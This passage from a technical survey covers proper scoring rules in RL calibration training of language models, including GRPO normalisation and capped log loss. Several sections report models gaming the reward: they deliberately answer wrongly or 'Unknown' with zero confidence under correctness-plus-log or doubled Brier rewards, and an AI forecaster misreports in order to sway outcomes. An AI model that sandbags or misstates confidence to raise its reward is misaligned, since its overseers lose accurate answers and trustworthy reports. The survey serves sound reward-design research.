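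They also prove that these errors are typical. For every strictly proper score and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some form of influence makes another report better, even when only one honest report exists. If the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, measured as the length of the difference between the two vectors.

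With two outcomes, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small. By the formula, its curvature has to be large compared with the difference between the rewards, which an exponential score achieves. But the stakes then become very uneven. If the error is to stay below 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, a small misreport near a probability of two thirds has to lose about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, and they warn that a model trained on one could predict poorly where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible influence of a given strength.

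Even an honest report can be harmful. In the bank example, a forecast of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run would be honest, because making the forecast would produce that chance. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. A dishonest report scores better than either. If the AI forecasts a run with certainty, the chance of a run rises to 94.6 percent and the expected loss falls to 0.054. The log score also favours predicting a run, with a best report of about 97 percent.

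Whether training creates this incentive depends on the algorithm. A supervised training step differentiates the score while treating the observed outcome as fixed. This moves the report towards the outcome's probability given the previous report, so if training converges, it will usually converge on an honest report. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, make reports more likely when they earn more reward, including reward from making the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore expect these methods to find the distorted optimum.

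This difference matters only if reports influence outcomes during training. When a model trains on questions about past events, each sampled report is scored against the same recorded outcome, so GRPO cannot reward it for changing that outcome. A model could still behave differently after deployment, but the training reward would not be the direct cause.

### Risk aversion and stakes in the outcome

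Proper scores were designed for forecasters who maximise their average payment, but people often accept a lower average in exchange for less risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 instead of 0.75.

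Milder risk aversion produces a smaller shift. Suppose a person's satisfaction $u$ grows more slowly as their wealth rises. Under the quadratic rule, the best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'(\text{wealth if the event happens})}{u'(\text{wealth if it does not})}.$$

If satisfaction is the square root of the payment, the analyst reports about 0.69 instead of 0.75. This hedging moves reports towards 0.5. Someone who already stands to gain from the event also has a reason to report a lower probability, because extra money is worth more to them if the event does not happen. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, study such stakes, larger payments and opportunities to hedge elsewhere, and find complex distortions in the reports.

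One solution is to change the payment. If satisfaction is the square root of money, paying the square of a proper score makes honest reporting optimal again. Choosing the right payment this way requires knowing the person's attitude to risk, so Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed a different method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, where a more accurate report earns a better chance of a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should then report honestly.

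When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, told participants exactly how this rule rewarded them, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports tended towards the middle. People were most truthful when they did not know the numbers behind the rewards. In the published version of the study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) let people choose directly among the possible incentives, and most did not choose the one that theory says is best. The false reports therefore came at least partly from misunderstanding the rule, which is a reason not to treat human reports towards the middle as evidence about the score itself.

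A prize also doesn't remove personal stakes in the outcome. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) points out that a party's supporter may value the prize more if the party wins the election, and will then overstate its chances. Tsakas proposes a test in which the supporter chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either the supporter wins the prize and the experimenter donates to the party, or neither happens. In the second, the supporter wins the prize or the party gets the donation, but not both. A supporter who prefers the first toss has overstated the party's chances, because they want the prize most when the party is most likely to win.

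Training a model to maximise its average reward favours a gamble with an average of 81.25 over a certain reward of 75, so risk aversion does not carry over to the model. The problem would return if a developer applied a function such as a square root to the reward before averaging it.

A fixed reward when the event happens doesn't distort the model's report either, as long as the report cannot affect the event. But multiplying the score by a different amount for each outcome does distort it. If the score counts double when the event happens and the true probability is 0.5, the model does best to report 0.667. The best report is the same under the log, Brier and spherical scores, because doubling the weight of an outcome has the same effect on the average reward as doubling its odds.

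### Contests with a single prize

Many forecasting contests use a proper score but give a prize only to the forecaster with the best total. Forecasters then care about their chance of coming first rather than their average score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who believe an event has an 80 and a 90 percent chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20 percent chance. If the first forecaster instead reports just over 90 percent, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80 percent chance.

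Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, described modelling both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searching for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that no number of events is enough to make every forecaster in a contest honest. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 32 events has a 90 percent chance of happening, while the others know nothing and report 50 percent. Under the Brier score, an expert who honestly reports 90 percent beats them only if at least 23 of the events happen. An expert who reports 70 percent needs only 20. The hedged report has a worse average score, but it makes the expert more likely to win. A forecaster who is behind has an incentive to exaggerate and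 hope for luck. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best in every case only if it picks its winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on their own score minus the others' average score. Forecasters can't control the others' scores, so reporting honestly gives them the best chance of winning.

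GRPO also subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Training only on the best-scoring response in each group would create winner-take-all incentives, but subtracting the average does not do so by itself. If an event has a 70 percent chance and the sampled reports range from 0.5 to 0.9, the best-scoring report is 0.9 when the event happens and 0.5 when it does not, so a model trained only on the best-scoring responses would never train on a sampled report of 0.7.

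## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

A model that writes both an answer and its confidence can influence the event it forecasts, which is whether the answer is right. It can guarantee a wrong answer by writing nonsense. So, as an earlier example showed, a model whose only reward is the Brier score does best to answer wrongly and report a confidence of 0. The usual remedy is to add a reward for correct answers, but this works only if that reward is large enough compared with the score.

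### When failing on purpose pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 in addition to the score, and the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Because the score is proper, the best confidence to report for that answer is $p$. With the single-term Brier score, an honest report has an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2 .$$

With the log score, it is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

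An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0 under both rewards. Under the Brier reward, the expected reward $p^2$ is positive for any answer that might be right and rises with $p$, so the likelier of two answers always has the higher expected reward. Under the log reward, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 0.648, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

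Doubling the weight on the Brier score creates the same problem. The expected reward becomes $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt.

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
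| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Failing on purpose can increase a model's total reward because a proper score penalizes even an honest forecaster for being uncertain. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence has an expected log loss of 0.69, which is more than its expected reward of 0.5 for correct answers. A model that fails on purpose can avoid the log loss by reporting zero confidence in its answer.

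Besides writing nonsense, a model can exploit the log reward by choosing a valid answer that is unlikely to be right. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected rewards for choosing them are −0.27, −0.31, −0.30 and −0.23 respectively, so it does best to pick the least likely option. With only two options and no way to give an invalid answer, it does best to pick the more likely one. For example, options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same expected log loss, but the first is right more often. Deliberate failure is easiest on open-ended questions, because a reply such as "Unknown" counts as wrong.

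### What makes a joint reward safe

Damani and colleagues proved that, with the Brier score added to a reward of 1 for correctness, a model can't raise its expected reward by choosing an answer less likely to be correct. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended the proof to rewards whose bonus for a right answer can depend on the reported confidence.

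Let $f(c)$ be the total reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the total reward for a wrong one. If $f(c) \ge g(c)$ for every $c$, a model cannot gain by answering wrong on purpose. Suppose it has chosen the less likely of two answers and the best confidence for that answer. If it switches to the likelier answer and keeps the same confidence, it gets $f(c)$ more often and $g(c)$ less often, so its expected reward cannot fall. Adjusting the confidence for the new answer can only raise the reward further.

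The condition is also necessary if the reward is smooth and proper. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right expects to earn $V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$. This changes with $p$ at the rate

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\big[\,p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\,\big].$$

The bracket is zero because the honest report maximizes the expected score, so a small change in the report has no first-order effect. That leaves $V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$. If a wrong answer scores higher than a right one at some confidence, a model with that chance of being right can raise its expected score by choosing an answer slightly less likely to be right.

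Under a proper reward, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, so $f-g$ is smallest at the lowest confidence the model can report, and only that value needs checking. For correctness plus Brier, $f(c)-g(c)=2c$, which is never negative. With the Brier score doubled, the difference is $4c-1$, which is negative below 0.25. With the log score, it is $1+\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which falls without limit as $c$ approaches 0. If the model can report any confidence above 0, no finite reward for correctness keeps this difference from going negative.

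Damani and colleagues state their general result for bounded scores with a fixed reward $\lambda$ for correctness. The reward is safe if, at every confidence, the loss for a right answer exceeds the loss for a wrong answer by at most $\lambda$. The ordinary Brier and spherical scores both meet this condition with $\lambda=1$. The doubled Brier score is also bounded, but it requires $\lambda \ge 2$.

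### Safe rewards as a set of quizzes

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for discouraging language models from guessing. Under this proposal, a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer scores $-3$.

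As in Schervish's result, a reported confidence stands for a decision at every threshold, so a model that reports 0.6 answers in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and declines in the rest. With a non-negative weight $w(t)$ on each quiz, the rewards are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward of the smooth kind they study has this form, apart from one constant added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong answers. The weights $w(t)=2(1-t)$ give the correctness-plus-Brier reward.

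Giving every quiz the same weight produces a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. They call this the Brier-log hybrid, and it shows that a safe reward does not have to be bounded. The hybrid is safe because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0, yet its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

The hybrid also helps show which part of the log score causes the problem. The log reward plus 1 equals the hybrid plus its mirror image. The mirror image gives a reward of $1-c+\ln c$ for a right answer and $1-c$ for a wrong one, so it rewards wrong answers more, because $\ln c$ is negative for $c<1$. The hybrid keeps the log score's severe penalty for confident errors but drops its severe penalty for right answers given with little confidence.

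Sometimes a developer may want the model to abstain, such as when a wrong medical answer could do harm. Tan and colleagues show how to adjust a safe reward so that the honest expected reward falls until the chance of success reaches a chosen point and rises after it. They describe that point as the threshold below which it is better to abstain, but the true threshold is higher. With the Brier score and a turning point of 0.25, an honest attempt has a lower expected reward than certain failure until the chance of success reaches 0.5. A developer who wants the model to attempt only questions with a chance of success above 0.5 would therefore set the turning point at 0.25, by doubling the Brier score.

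### Training with correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in that answer.

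The table compares this model with the untrained one and with one trained only for correctness. The first two result columns are for HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The last two are averages over six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
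| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score greatly improved calibration and had little effect on accuracy. The results were similar when the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three mathematics sets, accuracy was 72.7 percent with the Brier score and 72.9 percent without it, while the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. When the researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2, a model from a different family, adding the Brier score lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23.

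The model trained with the Brier score also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and the analysis alone could have improved its calibration. To check this, Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, and its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with the score.

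Calibration on unfamiliar questions was still poor, with an average ECE of 0.21. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1, even though at most one answer could be right.

### Keeping the answer out of the reward

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to fix the answer before training the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this with a log reward, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trivia questions. The model first answered the question. In a separate step, it was given the question and its own answer, and wrote a confidence from 0 to 10. Training changed only the probabilities of the confidence tokens, so it could not reward the model for choosing a bad answer.

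Before training, the model answered about 63 percent of the trivia questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.35. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training substantially improved calibration, including on commonsense and medical questions the model had not been trained on. A log reward can therefore train confidence without leading the model to deliberately answer wrongly, as long as the model cannot raise its score by changing its answer. However, this method does not teach the model to answer better.

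Damani and colleagues tested the effect of this separation on their correctness-trained model, which was right 63 percent of the time. They continued training it with the Brier score alone. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to 0 while its Brier score and ECE were perfect. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0 percent and the ECE was 0.08.

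That ECE is worse than the 0.03 from training the answer and confidence together. But the joint training started from the base model, while the separate training started from a model that correctness rewards had already made overconfident. The comparison therefore does not show that joint training itself is better.

### Log and Brier rewards on the same questions

To test the prediction that rewarding correctness plus the log score would lead a model to fail deliberately, Damani and colleagues first designed a task with high unavoidable uncertainty. A hidden distribution sets the chance of each of five options. The model sees between zero and five past draws and must predict the next one. The instructions also allow it to answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0.

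After 10,000 training examples, the model trained with correctness plus Brier was right 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with correctness plus log answered −1 to nearly every question, and its accuracy was 0. The theory predicts this for a task in which the best guess is usually well below 65 percent likely to be right. However, the instructions told the model about the invalid answer, which made the failure easy to discover.

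On HotpotQA, the log reward did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5 percent with the log score and 62.1 percent with the Brier score, and the ECEs were 0.07 and 0.03, respectively. Every test question included both relevant paragraphs, so this comparison could not have revealed a collapse that occurred only when paragraphs were missing.

Tan and colleagues looked for this kind of selective failure. Their main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and four datasets: ordinary HotpotQA, a version with paragraphs removed, and the mathematics problem sets BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and a small Gemma 4 model on the modified HotpotQA. The models reported confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

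The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen 2.5 model after training with each reward. The first three result columns group the modified HotpotQA questions by how many relevant paragraphs were left in.

| Reward | Both paragraphs | One paragraph | Neither | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.4% | 67.4% |
| Log or Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
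| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 63.4% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% | 67.1% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 43.3% | 66.6% |

With log or Brier alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy when both paragraphs were present and more than half when neither was. The log reward reduced accuracy more, as its higher threshold of 0.648 would suggest, and the relative drop was again greatest on the hardest questions. Late in training, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

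The Qwen 3 model showed the same pattern less strongly. On questions with neither paragraph, its accuracy was 21.3 percent with the correctness reward, 13.8 percent with the doubled Brier score and 10.5 percent with the log score. With both paragraphs, its accuracy was 66.6, 64.9 and 62.8 percent, respectively.

The thresholds do not predict exactly how much accuracy a model will lose. Models trained with the log and doubled Brier rewards failed completely on DeepMath, even though some of the questions must have been easy enough to be worth answering. This is possibly because the model started with an accuracy of only 16 percent, so giving up initially earned a higher reward than trying on most questions. Once it stopped trying, it no longer produced correct answers it could have learned from. On BigMath, the starting accuracy was 25 percent overall and 45 percent on the easiest third, and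 the log reward reduced final accuracy by only 4 percentage points. On ordinary HotpotQA, where a well-trained model is right about 66 percent of the time, the reduction was only 1 percentage point.

The model that gave up would have looked better on calibration measures alone. On the modified HotpotQA, that model, trained with correctness plus log, had an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the model trained with correctness plus Brier. It also gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one 97 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent. Giving up makes wrong answers easy to recognise, so these figures mean little without accuracy figures.

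The last row of the table shows that a log reward can be safe if its weight is small and the available confidences stay above 0. Tan and colleagues converted a written confidence $n$ to the probability $(n+0.5)/101$, so the lowest possible report was 1/202. They set the weight on the log score to $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19. At the lowest report, the reward is $1-\ln 202/\ln 202=0$ for a right answer and −0.001 for a wrong one. The reward is therefore higher for a right answer at every confidence the model can report, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

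### From overconfident to underconfident

A safe reward can still make some errors of confidence more costly than others. Suppose the true chance of success is $p$ and the model reports $c$. The regret depends on how sharply the honest expected reward $V$ curves between the two:

$$R(c,p)=\int_p^c (t-p)\,V''(t)\,dt .$$

If the curve bends more sharply as confidence rises, overstating the chance loses more than understating it by the same amount. If it bends less sharply, understating loses more. The Brier score has the same curvature everywhere, so it penalizes both errors equally, as Machete found.

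Tan and colleagues used this to construct two families of rewards. In the Overconfidence-$k$ family, the curvature is proportional to $1/(1+kc)$, which falls as confidence rises. In the Underconfidence-$k$ family, it is proportional to $1/(1+k(1-c))$, which rises with confidence. As $k$ grows large, the first family approaches the correctness-only reward and the second approaches the Brier-log hybrid. As $k$ approaches 0, both approach correctness plus Brier. The rewards can therefore be ordered from correctness only, at the overconfident end, to the hybrid, at the underconfident end.

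The next table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, after training with each reward. Negative numbers mean the model was underconfident. The first four columns of results are for Qwen 2.5 and the last is for Qwen 3.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 |
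| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Correctness + Brier | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 |

The models at the top of the table were clearly the most overconfident. Tan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence generally falls along the ordering, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath. There, the Overconfidence-1000 model was overconfident by 10 points and the Overconfidence-4 model by 19, the reverse of the expected order. They attribute this to responses in the wrong format, which affected accuracy. The same problem could explain why the correctness-only model was right only 45 percent of the time on that dataset, while the model trained with correctness plus log was right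 79 percent of the time.

The lower rows support the ordering less strongly. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the hybrid than with correctness plus Brier, and Qwen 2.5 was less overconfident with Overconfidence-4 than with any reward below it in the table. Most of the trend comes from the first two rewards, which also give the model little or no incentive to report its confidence accurately. If the true chance is 0.5, overstating it by 0.2 has a regret of 0.005 under Overconfidence-1000, and understating it by 0.2 has a regret of 0.009. Under correctness plus Brier, both regrets are 0.04. The models started out very overconfident, so a weak incentive could leave them that way even if it penalized overstatement and understatement equally.

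Opposite errors on easy and hard questions also partly cancel out in the averages. With the correctness-plus-Brier reward, the Qwen 2.5 model was 2 points overconfident on BigMath as a whole, but 9 points underconfident on the easiest third of the questions and 19 points overconfident on the hardest.

A safe reward can also weaken the incentive to get better at hard questions. When a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, a small increase in that chance raises the expected reward only a fifth as much under correctness plus Brier as under correctness alone, and about a tenth as much under the hybrid. On DeepMath, the Qwen 2.5 model trained with the hybrid was only 26.4 percent accurate, compared with 40.6 percent for correctness plus Brier and 42.4 percent for correctness alone. The weaker incentive may explain this, but the hybrid's accuracy was within 2 points of the correctness-only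 model's on the other three datasets.

### Size and steepness

Locality does not explain any of these differences, since there are only two outcomes, right and wrong. The experiments also show that the Brier score, like the log score, can cause deliberate failure. It did so at twice the usual weight but not at the usual weight, and the log score did not at a weight of 0.19.

To compare the shapes of the log, Brier and spherical scores, we can scale them as we did for the confidence bonuses. If a right answer earns 1, deliberate failure then beats an honest attempt below the following chances of success:

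| Score | Failing pays below |
|---|---|
| Log | 0.65 |
| Brier, doubled | 0.50 |
| Spherical, times 1.41 | 0.39 |

The log score has the highest threshold because its expected loss rises most steeply as an answer goes from certainly wrong to slightly likely. If an answer has a 1 percent chance of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the expected loss is 0.056 under the log score, 0.020 under the doubled Brier score and 0.014 under the scaled spherical score. The average reward for correctness is only 0.01, so under all three rules the model would score better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

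Reducing the weight of the Brier or spherical score to 1 removes the threshold, but reducing the weight of the log score only lowers it. If the model could report any confidence above 0, failing would still earn more reward than trying when the chance of success is below about 0.013 at a weight of 0.19, or below about one in 8,000 at a weight of 0.1. Few questions are likely to fall in that range, and a model that gives up on them loses almost no accuracy.

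## How optimisers, clipping and batch measures alter a proper score

Proofs that a model does best by reporting honestly assume that training maximises the average score. But training algorithms often rescale the score first, and developers sometimes cap it or replace it with one measure for a whole batch of questions. Any of these changes can make a dishonest report the best one.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

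Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average does not change the direction of the expected update, but the division can, because the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred.

In the earlier example, an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a model reports 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The honest report of 0.7 has the lower average log loss. The overconfident report of 0.9 has a slightly lower loss if the event happens (0.11 compared with 0.36) but a much higher loss if it does not (2.30 compared with 1.20). Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size. In a group split evenly between the two reports, 0.9 earns +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not. Its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes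 it more common.

The Brier score gives the same +0.4. Under any smooth, strictly proper score, whenever the sampled reports lie close together, a report slightly above the group's average receives a fixed reward if the event happens and an equal penalty if it does not. Its average reward is therefore proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the true probability. The linear rule has the same slope, and its best report is always 0 or 1.

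Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this with a log reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random success rate. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. With standard GRPO, it learned to report 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experimental results to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a measured property of cells.

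| Training method | ECE, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | ECE, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that also subtract an estimate of the usual reward but do not divide by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy barely differed between the methods because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the reported probability falls. The researchers also varied the tightness of clipping, PPO's limit on each update to the model, and found no effect on calibration.

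The bias develops during training. If a model's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards vary equally whether or not the event happens, and the division introduces no bias. Once the reports gather on one side of 0.5, the rewards vary more when the less likely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. This imbalance grows as the reports become more extreme.

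This argument requires that all responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. When each response also gives its own answer, as in training for correctness plus Brier, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the result does not directly apply.

### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the model's rewards when outcome $k$ occurs. With large groups, each update pushes the model towards

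$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the truth only if the rewards have the same standard deviation for every outcome.

For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's reported probabilities vary around them, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Under the log score, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.02 divided by the reported probability, or 0.033, 0.067 and 0.2 for the three outcomes. Dividing the true probabilities by these standard deviations gives 18, 4.5 and 0.5, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives the target in the table.

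| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target under the log score | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Target under the Brier score | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The Brier score distorts the target a little less here because the variation in its rewards is more even across the outcomes. Neither target is fixed, though, because the standard deviations change as the reports move towards it, which moves the target again.

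With three or more outcomes, the division can also make a model underconfident. Consider a case where the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the model varies only the probability it gives the first outcome, splitting the rest evenly. Raising that probability improves the score 40 percent of the time and worsens it 60 percent of the time. The division again makes the gains and losses equal in size, so training lowers the probability of the most likely outcome. The formula gives a target of about 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35 under the log score.

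The formula describes a single update for a model with fixed information. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used groups of 16 responses, and each response could find different evidence. To test the division, they trained with a Brier reward and with a log reward, each with and without the division, and compared 3,188 forecasts from each model after the same number of training steps.

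| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Brier loss | Log loss | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.01 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.52 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.13 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.54 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731, so training with the division made its probabilities worse. Unusable forecasts received the worst possible score, which explains about half the gap in Brier loss between the two models trained on the Brier reward, but almost none of the gap between the other two. When the researchers compared only questions where both models in a pair gave usable forecasts, the division still significantly worsened both scores, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division reported probabilities that were too extreme. These tests account for chance differences between questions but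 not between training runs.

### Capping the log loss

The log loss has no upper limit, so developers often cap it. In their log-reward runs, Ye and colleagues raised the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.001 whenever it was lower, which limits the loss to 6.91. They point out that the capped score is no longer proper.

To see how far the problem extends, let a yes-or-no event have a small true probability $p$. A report of 0 has no loss if the event does not happen and a loss of $\ln 1000 = 6.908$ if it does, so its expected loss is $6.908\,p$. If $p$ is at least 0.001, the cap does not affect an honest report, whose expected loss is

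$$-(1-p)\ln(1-p)-p\ln p\;\approx\;p\,(1-\ln p).$$

The approximation holds because $-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. Reporting 0 is therefore better when $6.908<1-\ln p$, which means

$$p<\frac{e}{1000}\approx 0.0027 .$$

If $p$ is 0.002, for example, the expected loss is 0.0138 for a report of 0 and 0.0144 for an honest report. Reporting 0 is also better when $p$ is below 0.001, because the loss if the event happens is 6.908 either way, and a report of 0 avoids the small loss if it does not. A model that minimised the expected loss exactly would never report a probability between 0 and 0.0027.

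The capped score is improper because the probabilities it uses for the two outcomes can sum to more than 1. A report of 0 is scored as a probability of 0.001 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, for a total of 1.001.

On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gains at most about 0.001 by reporting 0, but the gain grows with the number of unlikely outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of 0.96 and 20 others have 0.002 each, reporting 1 for the first and 0 for the rest reduces the expected loss from 0.288 to 0.276. In supervised training, the cap also makes the gradient zero whenever the actual outcome has a reported probability below 0.001, because a small change in that probability does not affect the loss. These are the confident errors that training with the log score would normally correct most strongly.

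A safer way to limit the loss on yes-or-no questions is to clip the report itself to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it. A report of 0 then gives the event a probability of 0.001 and its absence 0.999, which add up to 1. For a true probability of 0.002, the expected loss of reporting 0 rises to 0.0148, so the honest report is better again. The expected log loss falls as the report approaches the true probability from either side, so the best report is the allowed value nearest to the true probability. All reports below 0.001 get the same score, but reporting 0 never has a lower expected loss than reporting honestly.

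With more than two outcomes, a developer can raise any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and then rescale them all to add up to 1. An honest report is still the best if every true probability is at least 0.001.

### Rewarding a sampled option

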